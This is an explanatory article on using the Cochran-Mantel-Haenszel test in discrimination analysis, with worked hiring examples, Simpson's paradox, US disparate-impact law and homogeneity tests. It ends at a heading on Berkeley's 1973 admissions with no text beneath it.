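# The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test in discrimination analysis

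## Why combined totals can hide or invent a group difference

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test compares how often two groups receive a yes-or-no outcome, such as a job offer, when the people in the data did not all face the same odds. An analyst first sorts the cases into strata, which are subsets of cases that share some factor, such as the same job opening or credit band. The analyst then compares the groups within each stratum and combines those comparisons into a single result. William Cochran published a version of the test in 1954, and Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published theirs in 1959, for research on the causes of disease.

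In discrimination analysis, the two groups usually differ by race or sex, and the outcome may be a job, a promotion, a loan or a correct answer to an exam question. Courts and agencies often use methods other than the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, and some of those ignore strata. Combining the strata can hide or reverse a gap that exists in every stratum, or produce a gap that exists in none.

### Measuring the gap

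A hypothetical employer has two job openings, each with many vacancies and 300 applicants. In Opening 1, it hires 120 of 200 women and 70 of 100 men. In Opening 2, which is much more competitive, it hires 20 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men.

| | Hired | Not hired | Applicants | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1, women | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
| Opening 1, men | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
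| Opening 2, women | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Opening 2, men | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Both openings, women | 140 | 160 | 300 | 46.7% |
| Both openings, men | 130 | 170 | 300 | 43.3% |

The counts of women and men hired and not hired for one opening form a two-by-two table. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome.

Analysts can compare two selection rates with a single number in several ways. The rate difference is one rate minus the other, here 10 percentage points in each opening. The rate ratio is one rate divided by the other. In Opening 1, women's chance of a job is 60/70, or 86%, of men's. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds of an outcome are the number of people who get it divided by the number who do not. In Opening 1, a woman's odds are 120 to 80, or 1.5, and a man's are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so the odds ratio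 is 1.5/2.33, or 0.64. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Women compared with men | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Both openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | −10 points | −10 points | +3.3 points |
| Rate ratio | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Odds ratio | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

Each measure has a weakness. Kaye and Stern (2025) point out in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual that US federal judges consult on scientific evidence, that the rate difference is bound to look small when both rates are near zero. If an employer selects 5% of men and 1% of women, the difference is only 4 percentage points, yet a woman has one-fifth of a man's chance of selection. The rate ratio shows this disparity, but it depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. Here the rejection rates are 99% for women and 95% for men, a ratio of only 1.04.

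For the invented employer, the opening where women do worse depends on whether we compare hiring or rejection rates. By the ratio of hiring rates, women do worse in Opening 2 (0.67 against 0.86). By the ratio of rejection rates, they do worse in Opening 1, where the employer turns down 40% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 1.33 against 1.14 in Opening 2. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from hires to rejections only inverts it. That is a good reason to use it, and the CMH method works with odds ratios. But people misread the odds ratio as a ratio of chances. In Opening 1 it is 0.64, although women have 86% of men's chance of a job.

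### Simpson's paradox

Women's hiring rate is 10 percentage points below men's in each opening but 3.3 points above it in the totals. A group's overall rate is an average of its rates in the separate openings, weighted by the share of its applicants in each. Two-thirds of the women applied to Opening 1, so their overall rate is two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 20%, which is 46.7%. Only one-third of the men applied there, so theirs is one-third of 70% plus two-thirds of 30%, which is 43.3%. The women lead in the totals because a larger share of them applied to Opening 1, which hired 63% of its applicants, compared with 27% for Opening 2.

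The women's 3.3-point lead in the combined totals combines two effects. For either sex, the chance of a job is 40 points higher in Opening 1 than in Opening 2, and the share of women who applied to Opening 1 is 33.3 points higher than the share of men. This difference in applications adds 13.3 points (one-third of 40) to the women's lead, and the lower hiring rate for women within each opening subtracts 10. If the men had split their applications as the women did, with the same hiring rates in each opening, the employer would have hired 56.7% of them, and the totals would have shown the 10-point gap. Pooling would have done no harm here if both sexes had applied in the same proportions or if both openings had been equally hard to get into, because the 13.3 points would have been zero.

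Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A difference between groups in the combined data is a marginal association, and a difference that remains within strata is a conditional association. In the hiring example, the marginal association favours women and the conditional association favours men.

Totals can also show a gap that exists in none of the subgroups. Kaye and Stern give a hypothetical university, modelled on admissions data from Berkeley, that admits 350 of 800 men (44%) and 200 of 600 women (33%). Of its two colleges, Engineering admits half of its applicants of either sex (300 of 600 men and 100 of 200 women), and Business admits a quarter (50 of 200 men and 100 of 400 women). Neither college favours either sex. The gap in the totals arises entirely because most women applied to Business, the more selective college, while most men applied to Engineering. Kaye and Stern also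 call this Simpson's paradox, although some writers keep the name for reversals.

The choice of college is a confounding variable here, meaning a factor that is associated with group membership and also affects the outcome. The CMH test addresses confounding through stratification. It compares the groups separately among people with the same or nearly the same value of that variable.

An employer or university cannot explain away just any gap by pointing to some factor that the analyst left out, however. The factor has to be big enough. The statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out how big while studying whether something other than smoking could account for smokers' higher cancer rates, and Gastwirth, in *Employment Discrimination* (1992), adapts the result to hiring. Suppose a factor multiplies anyone's chance of success by k, and that a share f of the better-off group and a share g of the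 worse-off group have it. If nothing else separates the groups, the ratio of their success rates will be

(1 + f(k − 1)) / (1 + g(k − 1)).

That fraction is largest, and equals k, when everyone in the better-off group has the factor and no one in the other group does. So a factor that explains a ratio of R must multiply the chance of success by at least R and be at least R times as common in the better-off group. In the two-college example, men's admission rate is 1.31 times women's. Applying to engineering doubles an applicant's chance of admission, and 75% of men did so against 33% of women, 2.25 times the share. Both 2 and 2.25 exceed 1.31, and the formula gives 1.75/1.33, which equals the observed ratio, so the choice of college accounts for the whole gap. In general, Cornfield's two conditions are necessary for a factor to explain the whole gap, but not sufficient.

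Whether the comparison within strata is the fair one depends partly on why women and men applied where they did, so this arithmetic cannot settle the question.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Plaintiffs can sue under two theories. Disparate treatment requires proof that the employer intentionally treated people differently because of a protected trait. The Supreme Court accepted in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that courts can sometimes infer this motive from the differences in treatment themselves, so plaintiffs can use statistics as evidence of it. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent. It makes a neutral practice unlawful if the practice disproportionately burdens a protected group without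 adequate justification.

The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests, and neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. Gastwirth notes that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed one battery of such tests, a gap that is obvious without a formula.

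Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991, and a disparate-impact case that gets as far as summary judgment or trial now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

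Statistics matter most at the first step, where a plaintiff must show that a "particular" practice "causes" a disparity, and combined totals can obscure which practice did. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries showed that they filled most of the cannery jobs while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs outside the cannery line. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough even for an initial case, because the plaintiffs had to isolate the specific practice that produced it. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. If a woman at the invented employer blames an interview that only Opening 2 used, the combined totals are poor evidence for or against her claim, because half of the 600 applicants never had that interview.

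The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenges disparate-impact theory in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and it would confine the theory to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer passes the second step by showing that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs carry a heavier burden on causation and on alternatives. The opinion is advice to the executive branch and does not bind the courts. If judges adopted it, they would give less weight to a gap in selection rates alone and more to evidence tying the gap to one practice.

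### The four-fifths rule and two standard deviations

How large must a gap be before it counts as evidence? US practice has two rough answers.

The older regulatory approach is the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above that threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

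The four-fifths rule compares success rates, so it has the same weakness as the rate ratio. Gastwirth cites *Council 31 v. Ward*, a 1992 case in which 130 of 1,512 Black employees (8.6%) and 87 of 2,900 white employees (3%) lost their jobs in an employer's cutbacks. Black employees were nearly three times as likely to lose their jobs, and the probability of so large a disparity by chance was below one in a million. But the ratio of retention rates was 0.94, well above four-fifths. The ratio would still have been 0.86 if all 217 employees who lost their jobs had been Black.

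The rule may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel said the Guidelines were still in effect but declared them unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that the agency said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

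Courts also consider whether chance could explain a gap. An analyst starts from a null hypothesis, typically that the employer's choices had nothing to do with group membership. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if that hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below .05. Lawyers and judges often express the same information in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures the typical spread of outcomes around their average, which in a hiring case means the spread that random selection would produce. The analyst calculates how many women a random draw from the applicant pool would select on average, subtracts that from the actual number, and divides by the standard deviation.

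Two Supreme Court decisions in 1977 made two standard deviations the courts' customary threshold. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about grand jury selection in Texas, the Court remarked in a footnote that in large samples a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* used the same measure for teacher hiring. About 95% of outcomes in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the average, so the courts' threshold is nearly the same as the statisticians' .05.

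Neither convention adjusts for strata by itself. Both flag a problem in the two-college university's totals where there is none. Women's admission rate is about 76% of men's, and the university admitted 36 fewer women than a random draw would on average, a gap of nearly four standard deviations. For the invented employer's totals, neither convention flags a problem. The men's hiring rate is 93% of the women's. A random draw of 270 people from the 600 applicants would select 135 women on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. The employer hired 140 women, 0.8 standard deviations above that average, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

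An analyst can apply each convention to one opening at a time, and the Guidelines do refer to the selection process "for a job", but this gives a separate answer for each opening. Under the four-fifths rule, Opening 1 passes at 86% and Opening 2 fails at 67%. In each opening, the employer hired 6.7 fewer women than a random draw would on average. That is 1.7 standard deviations in Opening 1 and 1.8 in Opening 2, so neither reaches the threshold for significance. An employer's lawyer could truthfully tell a court that no single opening shows a significant shortfall and that the totals favour women. However, the two shortfalls are in the same direction, and the CMH test adds them together before measuring them against chance.

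## How the test is calculated

The CMH test comes from two papers with different aims. Cochran wrote *Some Methods for Strengthening the Common χ² Tests* (1954) about biologists who got too little out of their chi-squared tests. A chi-squared test takes each cell of a table, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected under the null hypothesis, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Squaring removes the direction of each difference, so the test is not aimed at any particular pattern and can miss a modest one that runs the same way through all the data. Cochran wanted researchers to first consider what pattern they expected and then test for it. For a series of two-by-two tables, he proposed a weighted average of the differences between the two groups, as Radhakrishna explains in *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables* (1965).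 Each difference keeps its sign in this average.

*Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959) addressed a problem in cancer research. A retrospective study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, looking back at how many in each group smoked, for example. If the patients are older than the comparison group, anything associated with age will look like a cause of the disease. Haenszel had worked on smoking and lung cancer for years and invited Mantel "to help out" with a paper on the method, according to Gail (1999) in *Some of Nathan Mantel's Contributions to Epidemiology*. Mantel and Haenszel's worked example used data on certain lung cancers in women. In the pooled data, the odds of disease for women who smoked more than a pack a day were 7.1 times those of women who had never smoked. After stratification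 by age and occupation, they were 10.7 times as high.

Mantel and Haenszel seem not to have known of Cochran's paper, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods. Their test adds up the same quantity as Cochran's and differs only in the variance and in a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Four years later, Mantel pointed out that the procedure would work for strata from any source, including prospective studies and laboratory experiments. It has been used in clinical trials for decades, and Glimm calls it a "workhorse" in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026). In discrimination analysis, sex or race replaces smoking, and getting the job replaces getting the disease.

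### The expected count in one opening

The calculation starts with the row and column totals of each stratum's table. For a job opening, these are the numbers of female applicants, male applicants, hires and rejections. The analyst treats all four totals as fixed, so the number of women hired determines the other three counts in the table. The analyst then works out how many women would have been hired, on average, if sex had played no part.

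In a small example, three women and four men apply for five vacancies. There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven applicants. Three include exactly one woman, 12 include two and six include all three. At least one woman must be hired because there are only four men. If the employer chooses at random, the chances of hiring one, two or three women are therefore 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. This is a hypergeometric distribution with a mean of 15/7, or about 2.14 women.

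Nobody has to list the possibilities for a larger opening, because the average and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) follow directly from the totals. With W women, M men, H hires, R rejections and N applicants in all,

expected number of women hired = W × H / N

variance = W × M × H × R / (N² × (N − 1)).

For the small opening, the first formula gives 3 × 5 / 7, which is 2.14 again, and the second gives 0.41. In Opening 1 of the invented employer, the expected number is 200 × 190 / 300, or 126.67. The employer hired 120 women, 6.67 fewer than expected. The variance is 15.53, so the standard deviation is 3.94.

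In *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, a chapter of a standard work on cancer statistics, Breslow and Day explain that fixing the totals removes a quantity nobody wants to test. In hiring, that quantity is how hard an opening is to get, which affects how many women the employer hires but not whether women and men had the same odds. Once the totals are fixed, the probabilities depend only on the odds ratio, and they are the same whether the researcher sampled people by group or by outcome. An analyst who samples hired and rejected applications and then looks up each person's sex can therefore use the same formulas as one who follows a sample of women and a sample of men.

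Treating the totals as fixed is realistic when an employer has a set number of vacancies. It is less realistic for an exam with a pass mark, because nobody decides in advance how many candidates will pass. In that case, fixing the totals is a mathematical convenience, though usually a harmless one.

### Adding up the openings

The analyst repeats the calculation for every stratum and adds up the deviations and the variances separately.

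| | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Expected | 126.67 | 26.67 | 153.33 |
| Deviation | −6.67 | −6.67 | −13.33 |
| Variance | 15.53 | 13.08 | 28.61 |

The test statistic is the square of the summed deviation divided by the summed variance:

(−13.33)² / 28.61 = 6.21.

If sex made no difference in either opening, the summed deviation divided by its standard deviation would roughly follow a standard normal distribution. The square of this ratio would then roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The number of strata does not change the degrees of freedom, because the analyst combines the strata into a single number before squaring. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 6.21 or more about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). In standard deviations, the unit the courts use, the shortfall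 of 13.33 women is 2.49.

Neither opening's shortfall reaches two standard deviations by itself, but the combined shortfall does. The two shortfalls of 6.67 add up to 13.33, while the standard deviations, 3.94 and 3.62, combine to only 5.35, because the test adds the variances and takes the square root of the sum. Adding the variances assumes that the openings are independent, which would be doubtful if many of the same people had applied to both.

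These figures illustrate Cochran's complaint about the ordinary chi-squared test. An analyst could instead add the separate chi-squared values for each opening (2.86 and 3.40). The sum, 6.26, is almost the same as the CMH statistic, but it has two degrees of freedom because each value was squared before the addition, which removed the direction of the gap. Its p-value is therefore 0.044, compared with 0.013 for the CMH test. Each further opening would add another degree of freedom and make a consistent pattern harder to detect.

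By contrast, the unstratified test on the combined totals gives a statistic of only 0.67 (p about 0.41), which is not statistically significant. Both calculations use the same 140 women hired, but stratification raises the expected number of women hired from 135 to 153.33, because most of the women applied to the opening where most applicants got a job.

Each stratum's deviation is also a weighted rate difference, as Glimm's version of the formula makes plain:

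deviation = (W × M / N) × (women's selection rate − men's selection rate).

In both openings the weight is 200 × 100 / 300, or 66.7, and the rate difference is −10 points, so the two deviations are identical. The weight depends on both the size of the stratum and how evenly the groups are mixed. An opening with 290 women and 10 men has as many applicants as Opening 1 but a weight of only 9.7. An opening with no men has a weight of zero, so it drops out of the test.

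Mantel and Haenszel used the same expression to plan how many people a study would need. A hundred women and a hundred men give a weight of 50. Increasing the number of men to ten thousand raises the weight only to 99. When the groups start out equal, enlarging just one of them can never more than double the information, so an analyst with few women in the data can't make up for the shortage by adding men.

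Cochran's version uses the same summed deviation but a slightly different variance. He fixed only the sizes of the two groups and treated the successes in each as a separate binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. His variance formula has N³ where Mantel and Haenszel's has N² × (N − 1). For the invented employer, this changes the statistic only from 6.21 to 6.23. But in a stratum of two people, Cochran's variance is half of Mantel and Haenszel's, so a test built on many such pairs would give a statistic twice as large. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) notes that the two versions rest on different probability models and diverge when strata are sparse. Software and textbooks generally use Mantel and Haenszel's variance under the joint name, and analysts who compare people in small groups should check that theirs does.

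### The continuity correction

Mantel and Haenszel also subtracted one-half from the size of the summed deviation before squaring it:

(13.33 − 0.5)² / 28.61 = 5.76.

The continuity correction raises the p-value from 0.013 to 0.016. It is used because the number of people hired is always a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. Breslow and Day explain it with a bar chart, in which the chance of each possible count is the area of a bar one unit wide, centred on that count. The chance of eight or more is the total area of the bars from eight upwards. The bar for eight begins at 7.5, so the matching area under the curve should begin there too.

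Statisticians disagree about whether to use the continuity correction. Breslow and Day recommend it because it brings the p-value closer to that of an exact calculation with fixed totals. They acknowledge that other authors reject that exact calculation as the standard and have constructed more powerful tests. Sánchez-Meca and Marín-Martínez (2000), in *Testing the significance of a common risk difference in meta-analysis*, used simulations to measure the correction's effect. They generated thousands of sets of 10, 20 or 40 two-by-two tables and tested each set at the 5% level. When the groups did not differ, the corrected test gave a false positive 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 5.0% for the uncorrected test and 5.1% for Cochran's version. The corrected test detected a real difference in 83.4% of the sets that had one, and the uncorrected test in 84.6%.

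These results do not really contradict Breslow and Day, because the simulation let the number of successes vary between runs instead of fixing it. The correction works as its supporters intend, but it makes the test slightly conservative if the totals were not fixed. Whether to apply it rarely matters with several hundred applicants, but with a few dozen it can move a p-value across .05, so an analyst should decide before looking at the results and report which version was used.

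### The common odds ratio

The test statistic depends on the number of people as well as on the size of the gap. If the invented employer had ten times as many applicants and hired them at the same rates, the statistic would be about ten times as large. For the size of the gap, Mantel and Haenszel proposed a single odds ratio across all strata. Call the women hired in a stratum a, the women rejected b, the men hired c and the men rejected d. Then

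common odds ratio = sum of (a × d / N) / sum of (b × c / N).

| | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × d / N | 12.00 | 9.33 | 21.33 |
| b × c / N | 18.67 | 16.00 | 34.67 |
| Odds ratio | 0.643 | 0.583 | 0.615 |

The result, 21.33 / 34.67 = 0.615, is an average of the two odds ratios, weighted by the b × c / N row. In every stratum, a × d / N minus b × c / N equals the deviation from the expected count, so the difference between the two sums is the summed deviation, −13.33. The common odds ratio is therefore 1 exactly when the summed deviation is zero, and the CMH test can also test whether the common odds ratio differs from 1.

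Mantel and Haenszel called the formula a compromise. The textbook alternative was maximum likelihood, which finds the odds ratio that makes the data most probable. That took heavy computation in 1959, and it assumed that the true odds ratio was the same in every stratum, which they dismissed as "usually untenable". They thought of their own figure simply as a sensible average. According to the 2015 history of these methods, however, the average is useful only if the odds ratios are roughly stable across strata. This condition is called homogeneity, and there are tests for it. In this example the two odds ratios are close enough that 0.615 describes both openings fairly well.

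The formula is still used for reasons other than ease of computation. Gail reports that later research found it very efficient when the odds ratio is constant, both with a few large strata and with many sparse ones. The alternatives do worse with sparse data. One of them averages the logarithms of the separate odds ratios, which fails if any stratum has a zero in any cell. The usual fix is to add one-half to every cell, but Breslow and Day warn that this produces an unacceptable bias when there are many small strata. The ordinary form of maximum likelihood is also biased and exaggerates the odds ratio's distance from 1.

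A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. Breslow and Day give a shortcut that uses only the common odds ratio and the uncorrected test statistic. For the invented employer, it gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.90. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the odds ratio moves away from 1.

So a woman's odds of getting the job are about 62% of the odds of a man who applied to the same opening. This does not mean that her chance is 62% of his. The Mantel-Haenszel method can also estimate the ratio of their chances, called the rate ratio, by dividing the sum of (a × M / N) by the sum of (c × W / N). For these data the rate ratio is 53.33 / 66.67, or exactly 0.80, which most readers will find easier to interpret than the odds ratio.

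*Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) raises another awkward property of odds ratios. Even if the odds ratio is the same in every stratum, the odds ratio in the pooled data will generally be closer to 1, with or without confounding. In an extreme example adapted from Mantel and Haenszel, one opening hires 1% of women and 5% of men, another hires 95% of women and 99% of men, and equal numbers of each sex apply to each. Men's odds are 5.2 times women's in both openings. In the totals, the employer hires 48% of women and 52% of men, and the odds ratio is only 1.17. The rate difference is 4 percentage points in each opening and in the totals. An odds ratio that moves away from 1 after stratification therefore does not necessarily reveal a hidden bias, because some of the movement may come from the arithmetic of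 odds.

### Small strata and small samples

Many employers fill one vacancy at a time, which leaves an analyst with a long list of small tables. Suppose an employer fills 30 such vacancies, each from a pool of two women and eight men, and hires two women and 28 men in total. Hiring a man for a single opening shows nothing, since a random draw would pick a man 80% of the time. Over all 30 openings, the expected number of women hired is 6 and the summed variance is 4.8. The employer therefore hires 4 fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 1.8 standard deviations.

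This works because the approximation applies to the sum. Mantel and Haenszel pointed out that a sum of many separate counts quickly approaches a normal distribution, even if none of the counts is close to normal. *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Statistics*, a page in the manual for the statistics program SAS, likewise states that the CMH test needs only a large sample overall, whereas adding up separate chi-squared values needs a large sample in every stratum. Schnuerch and colleagues go further than the theory requires when they write that the test needs a minimum amount of information in each stratum. They are concerned with trials of 150 patients or fewer, where splitting the data finely can leave too little information in total.

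The common odds ratio can also be calculated for this employer. All 30 tables contain a zero, because with one vacancy either no woman or no man gets the job. Each table's odds ratio is therefore either zero or undefined, but the two sums are 1.6 and 5.6, which gives a common odds ratio of 0.29.

How large must the whole sample be? Analysts commonly use the Mantel-Fleiss criterion, which Nathan Mantel and Joseph Fleiss published in 1980. It has three steps:

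1. Add up the expected number of women hired over all strata.
2. Work out the smallest and the largest total that the fixed margins would allow. In each stratum the smallest number is zero, or the number of hires minus the number of men if that is more. The largest is the number of women or the number of hires, whichever is less.
3. Check that the expected total is at least 5 away from both extremes.

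For the original two openings, the expected total is 153.33 and the possible range is 90 to 270. The minimum is 90 because Opening 1 had 190 vacancies and only 100 men, so at least 90 women had to be hired. The nearer extreme is 63 away, so the approximation is safe. For the 30 single vacancies, the expected total is 6 and the range is 0 to 30, so they pass narrowly. Ten such openings would fail, with an expected total of 2.

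Breslow and Day describe the criterion as adequate for p-values of about 0.05 and above, so the approximation may still be imprecise for smaller p-values even when the criterion is met. It can also be somewhat off near 0.05. For the 30 openings, the exact probability that a random draw would select two women or fewer is 0.044. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.055 with the continuity correction and 0.034 without it.

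When the data fail the criterion, an analyst can do the exact calculation, which uses the hypergeometric probabilities themselves. Take two openings like the one with three women, four men and five vacancies. Each can produce one, two or three women hired, with probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Multiplying the probabilities for every combination and collecting those with the same total gives:

| Women hired in total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
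|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/49 | 8/49 | 20/49 | 16/49 | 4/49 |

If the employer hired only two women, the probability of a total that low is 1/49, or 0.020. The approximation gives 0.024 with the correction and 0.006 without it, so the correction brings it much closer to the exact value. More strata require more multiplication, which programs such as SAS do automatically.

The exact method still requires a choice about how to count results in the opposite direction. One convention doubles the one-sided probability, which gives 0.041 in this example. Another adds up the probabilities of all totals that are no more likely than the actual one. No other total is as unlikely as two women, so this convention gives 0.020. SAS reports both versions and a third, and two experts could both report "exact" figures that differ by a factor of two.

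### Several groups and ordered outcomes

The calculation so far compares two groups on two outcomes. Generalised versions of the test exist for employers' records with more than two groups, such as four racial groups, or more than two outcomes, such as performance ratings from 1 to 5.

With several groups, the analyst calculates a deviation for each group in each stratum and sums over the strata as before. The number of jobs in a stratum is fixed, so if one group gets more than expected, the others must get fewer, and the deviations add up to zero. The analyst therefore leaves one group out and combines the rest with a formula that allows for the correlations between them. Mantel and Haenszel did this for three levels of smoking and got a statistic of 28.43 with two degrees of freedom. They also noted that the combined statistic always lies between the largest of the separate chi-squared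 values for each level (23.42 in their data) and the sum of all of them (45.55). These limits often show whether a result is significant without the full calculation, which was useful when the work was done by hand.

SAS calculates three generalised statistics, each aimed at a different pattern:

- The general association statistic looks for any difference between the groups in any stratum. It makes no use of the order of the categories. With four racial groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it has three degrees of freedom.
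- The row mean scores statistic is for outcomes with an order, such as performance ratings. The analyst gives each rating a score and the test compares the groups' average scores.
- The correlation statistic needs an order on both sides, for example age bands and ratings, and looks for a straight-line trend. It always has one degree of freedom.

Mantel introduced the trend test in 1963. Gail describes how Mantel and a colleague applied it to Down's syndrome, scoring children by birth order from first to fifth or later. Later-born children tend to have older mothers, so the effects of birth order and the mother's age are easy to confuse. After stratifying by the mother's age and the study period, Mantel and his colleague found no significant association between birth order and Down's syndrome (a statistic of 2.49). The corresponding statistic for the mother's age was 1,840.

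With two groups and two outcomes, all three statistics equal the ordinary CMH statistic without the continuity correction. With more categories, they can disagree, and the choice between them is much the same as the one Cochran described in 1954. A test aimed at a trend is more likely to detect one, but it may miss a gap that affects only a group in the middle. The general association statistic can detect such a gap, but it uses more degrees of freedom, and a significant result does not identify which group fared worse. The analyst has to compare the groups two at a time to find that out.

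## What a significant or non-significant result means

The null hypothesis of the CMH test is that the two groups have the same chance of the outcome within every stratum. For the invented employer, this would mean that women and men had equal odds of a job in Opening 1 and equal odds in Opening 2, even though Opening 2 was much harder to get into. If OR₁ is the odds ratio in the first stratum, OR₂ the odds ratio in the second and so on up to stratum K, the hypothesis is

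OR₁ = OR₂ = … = OR_K = 1.

A significant result is evidence that at least one of these odds ratios differs from 1. It does not identify which one, or show that they all do. Glimm shows that, in large samples, a one-sided version of the test is also valid for testing the broader hypothesis that no stratum has a gap in the direction of interest. A significant shortfall of women is therefore evidence that women had a lower chance than men in at least one opening, though they may have had an equal or better chance in others.

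Homogeneity is a weaker condition than the null hypothesis. It requires the odds ratio to be the same in every stratum, while the null hypothesis also requires that ratio to equal 1. If women's odds were exactly 0.6 times men's in every opening, homogeneity would hold but the null hypothesis would be false.

The CMH test's p-value describes what would happen if every odds ratio were 1, so the calculation is correct whether or not the real odds ratios vary. R Documentation's *mantelhaen.test*, the manual page for the test in the statistics program R, is therefore too strong when it says of one example that the test "cannot be used" because the odds ratios differ significantly between strata. When odds ratios do differ, however, the common odds ratio may not describe any of the strata well, and the test may miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different strata.

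### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose an employer has two openings, each with 100 female and 100 male applicants. In the first it hires 60 women and 40 men, and in the second 40 women and 60 men.

| | First opening | Second opening | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deviation | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Variance | 12.56 | 12.56 | 25.13 |
| Odds ratio, women to men | 2.25 | 0.44 | |

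Each deviation is 2.8 standard deviations from zero (p ≈ 0.005), so the gap in each opening is significant on its own. But the deviations cancel, so the CMH statistic is exactly zero and the common odds ratio is exactly 1. Men who missed out on the first job and women who missed out on the second could each have grounds for complaint, but the test would not detect either gap.

The CMH test keeps the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The sum of the separate chi-squared values, which ignores direction, is 15.9 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0003). The SAS manual warns that the CMH test has low power when some strata point the opposite way from others. According to the manual, a non-significant result means either that there is no association or that no pattern is strong or consistent enough to dominate the others.

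### Testing for homogeneity

The Breslow-Day test is the usual way to check whether the odds ratios vary across strata more than chance would explain. For each stratum, the analyst calculates how many women the employer would have hired if the odds ratio there had equaled the common one, with the row and column totals unchanged. The analyst then squares the difference between this number and the actual count, divides by the variance, and adds up the results across strata. If the true odds ratios are equal, the total roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are strata. SAS also offers Tarone's adjustment, which subtracts a small amount from the total to make the approximation more accurate.

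For the invented employer of the earlier sections, the common odds ratio of 0.615 implies 119.4 women hired in Opening 1 and 20.6 in Opening 2, close to the actual 120 and 20. The Breslow-Day statistic is only 0.06 (p about 0.80), so there is no reason to doubt that the odds ratio is the same in both openings, although the CMH test rejects an odds ratio of 1. For the employer whose gaps cancel, the Breslow-Day statistic is 16 (p < 0.0001), which is strong evidence that the odds ratio differs between openings, but the CMH statistic is zero.

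The Breslow-Day test needs much more data than the CMH test. According to SAS, every stratum should be fairly large and at least 80% of the expected cell counts should be above 5, and even then the test may have little power against some patterns.

Zelen's exact test avoids the large-sample approximation. It uses every set of tables with the same row and column totals in each stratum and the same overall number of women hired. The p-value is the combined probability of all the sets that are no more likely than the observed one. If two openings again each have three women, four men and five vacancies, and the employer hires four women in total, it could have hired two from each opening, one from the first and three from the second, or three from the first and one from the second. The probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An uneven split therefore has a p-value of 0.2, the lowest possible, so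 no result with that total could be significant.

Homogeneity tests are even less informative when each stratum is a single vacancy. For the employer with 30 openings, each with two women and eight men competing for one job, all ways of distributing the two women hired across the openings are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Zelen's exact test therefore gives a p-value of 1 whichever openings they filled. With small strata, a non-significant homogeneity test is very weak evidence that the gap was the same in every stratum.

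### Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973

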